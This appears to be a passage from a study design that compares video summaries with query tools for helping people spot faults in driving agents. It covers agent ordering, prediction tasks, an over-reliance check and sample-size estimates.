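Agents A and B would come first, in random order, because anyone who had already looked for faults in C and D would expect to find one in every agent. Agent A tests whether people find a problem that nobody has warned them about. Agent B shows how many people see a problem that isn't there. Agent D tests what people do when their query language lacks the predicate they need. They might find the pattern by watching clips, settle for a wrong explanation that the menus can express, or realise that the tool can't answer the question.

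After each agent, participants would describe any fault they found and say how sure they were. They would then watch short new clips that stop just before the agent acts, and predict its next action. Half the clips would be near misses, such as agent C in lane 3 with an empty road ahead. Someone who had only learnt that "lane 3 is dangerous" would get these wrong. The researchers should also publish how often each fault appears in the HIGHLIGHTS clips, because participants can't learn about a fault from a summary that never shows it.

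The trial would end with a separate exercise to measure over-reliance. The software would deliberately mistranslate some of the ordinary-language questions, for example by leaving out a condition, and the group's answers would show how often people notice from the clips or the paraphrase that the system has answered a different question.

If half of the people with a query tool found a given fault and only a fifth of those with the summary did, as with the exact trigger in the ASQ-IT study, the trial would need about 55 people in each group, or 275 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This allows for four planned comparisons: each query tool against the summary, and the menus against matched viewing. But small studies often exaggerate differences. If the true rates were 35 and 20 per cent, each group would need nearly 200 people.

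Queries are most likely to outperform summaries on agent C, where people know what kind of behaviour to look for. Summaries are most likely to do better on agent A, provided that the agent's own values make the drifting look important. If each tool did work better on the agent that suits it, that would support showing newcomers a summary first and then letting them ask questions about whatever surprises them.
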